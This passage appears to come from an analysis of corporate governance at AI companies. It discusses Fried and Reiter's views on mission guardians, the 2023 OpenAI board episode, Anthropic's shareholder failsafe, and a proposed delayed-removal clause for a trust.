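Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. The directors put investors at great risk, apparently partly for safety, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left for ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

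Two cases are limited evidence. The boycott may not have caused all of Unilever's loss in value, and Ben & Jerry's had kept the same arrangement for two decades before the crisis. The result also depended on Unilever's power to transfer the Israeli business. A supporter of strong guardians could conclude that the directors failed because they had too little power over the assets. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes he discusses.

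In their May 2026 paper, Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic safer for investors because a supermajority of shareholders could dismiss its guardians, a power the company called a "failsafe". They acknowledged that this also makes the guardians more likely to give in. If the founders and employees now hold enough votes to overrule the trust, the failsafe protects outside investors less than they expected.

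A charter could let shareholders remove an independent trust only after a delay. Quarry might let them dismiss the trust with 60% of the capped votes, but require a second vote six months later. The delay would give small holders time to organise and the trust time to explain its decision. It would also leave a reckless trust in office for six months, so the charter might let an independent arbitrator suspend specific decisions that threatened the company's survival.
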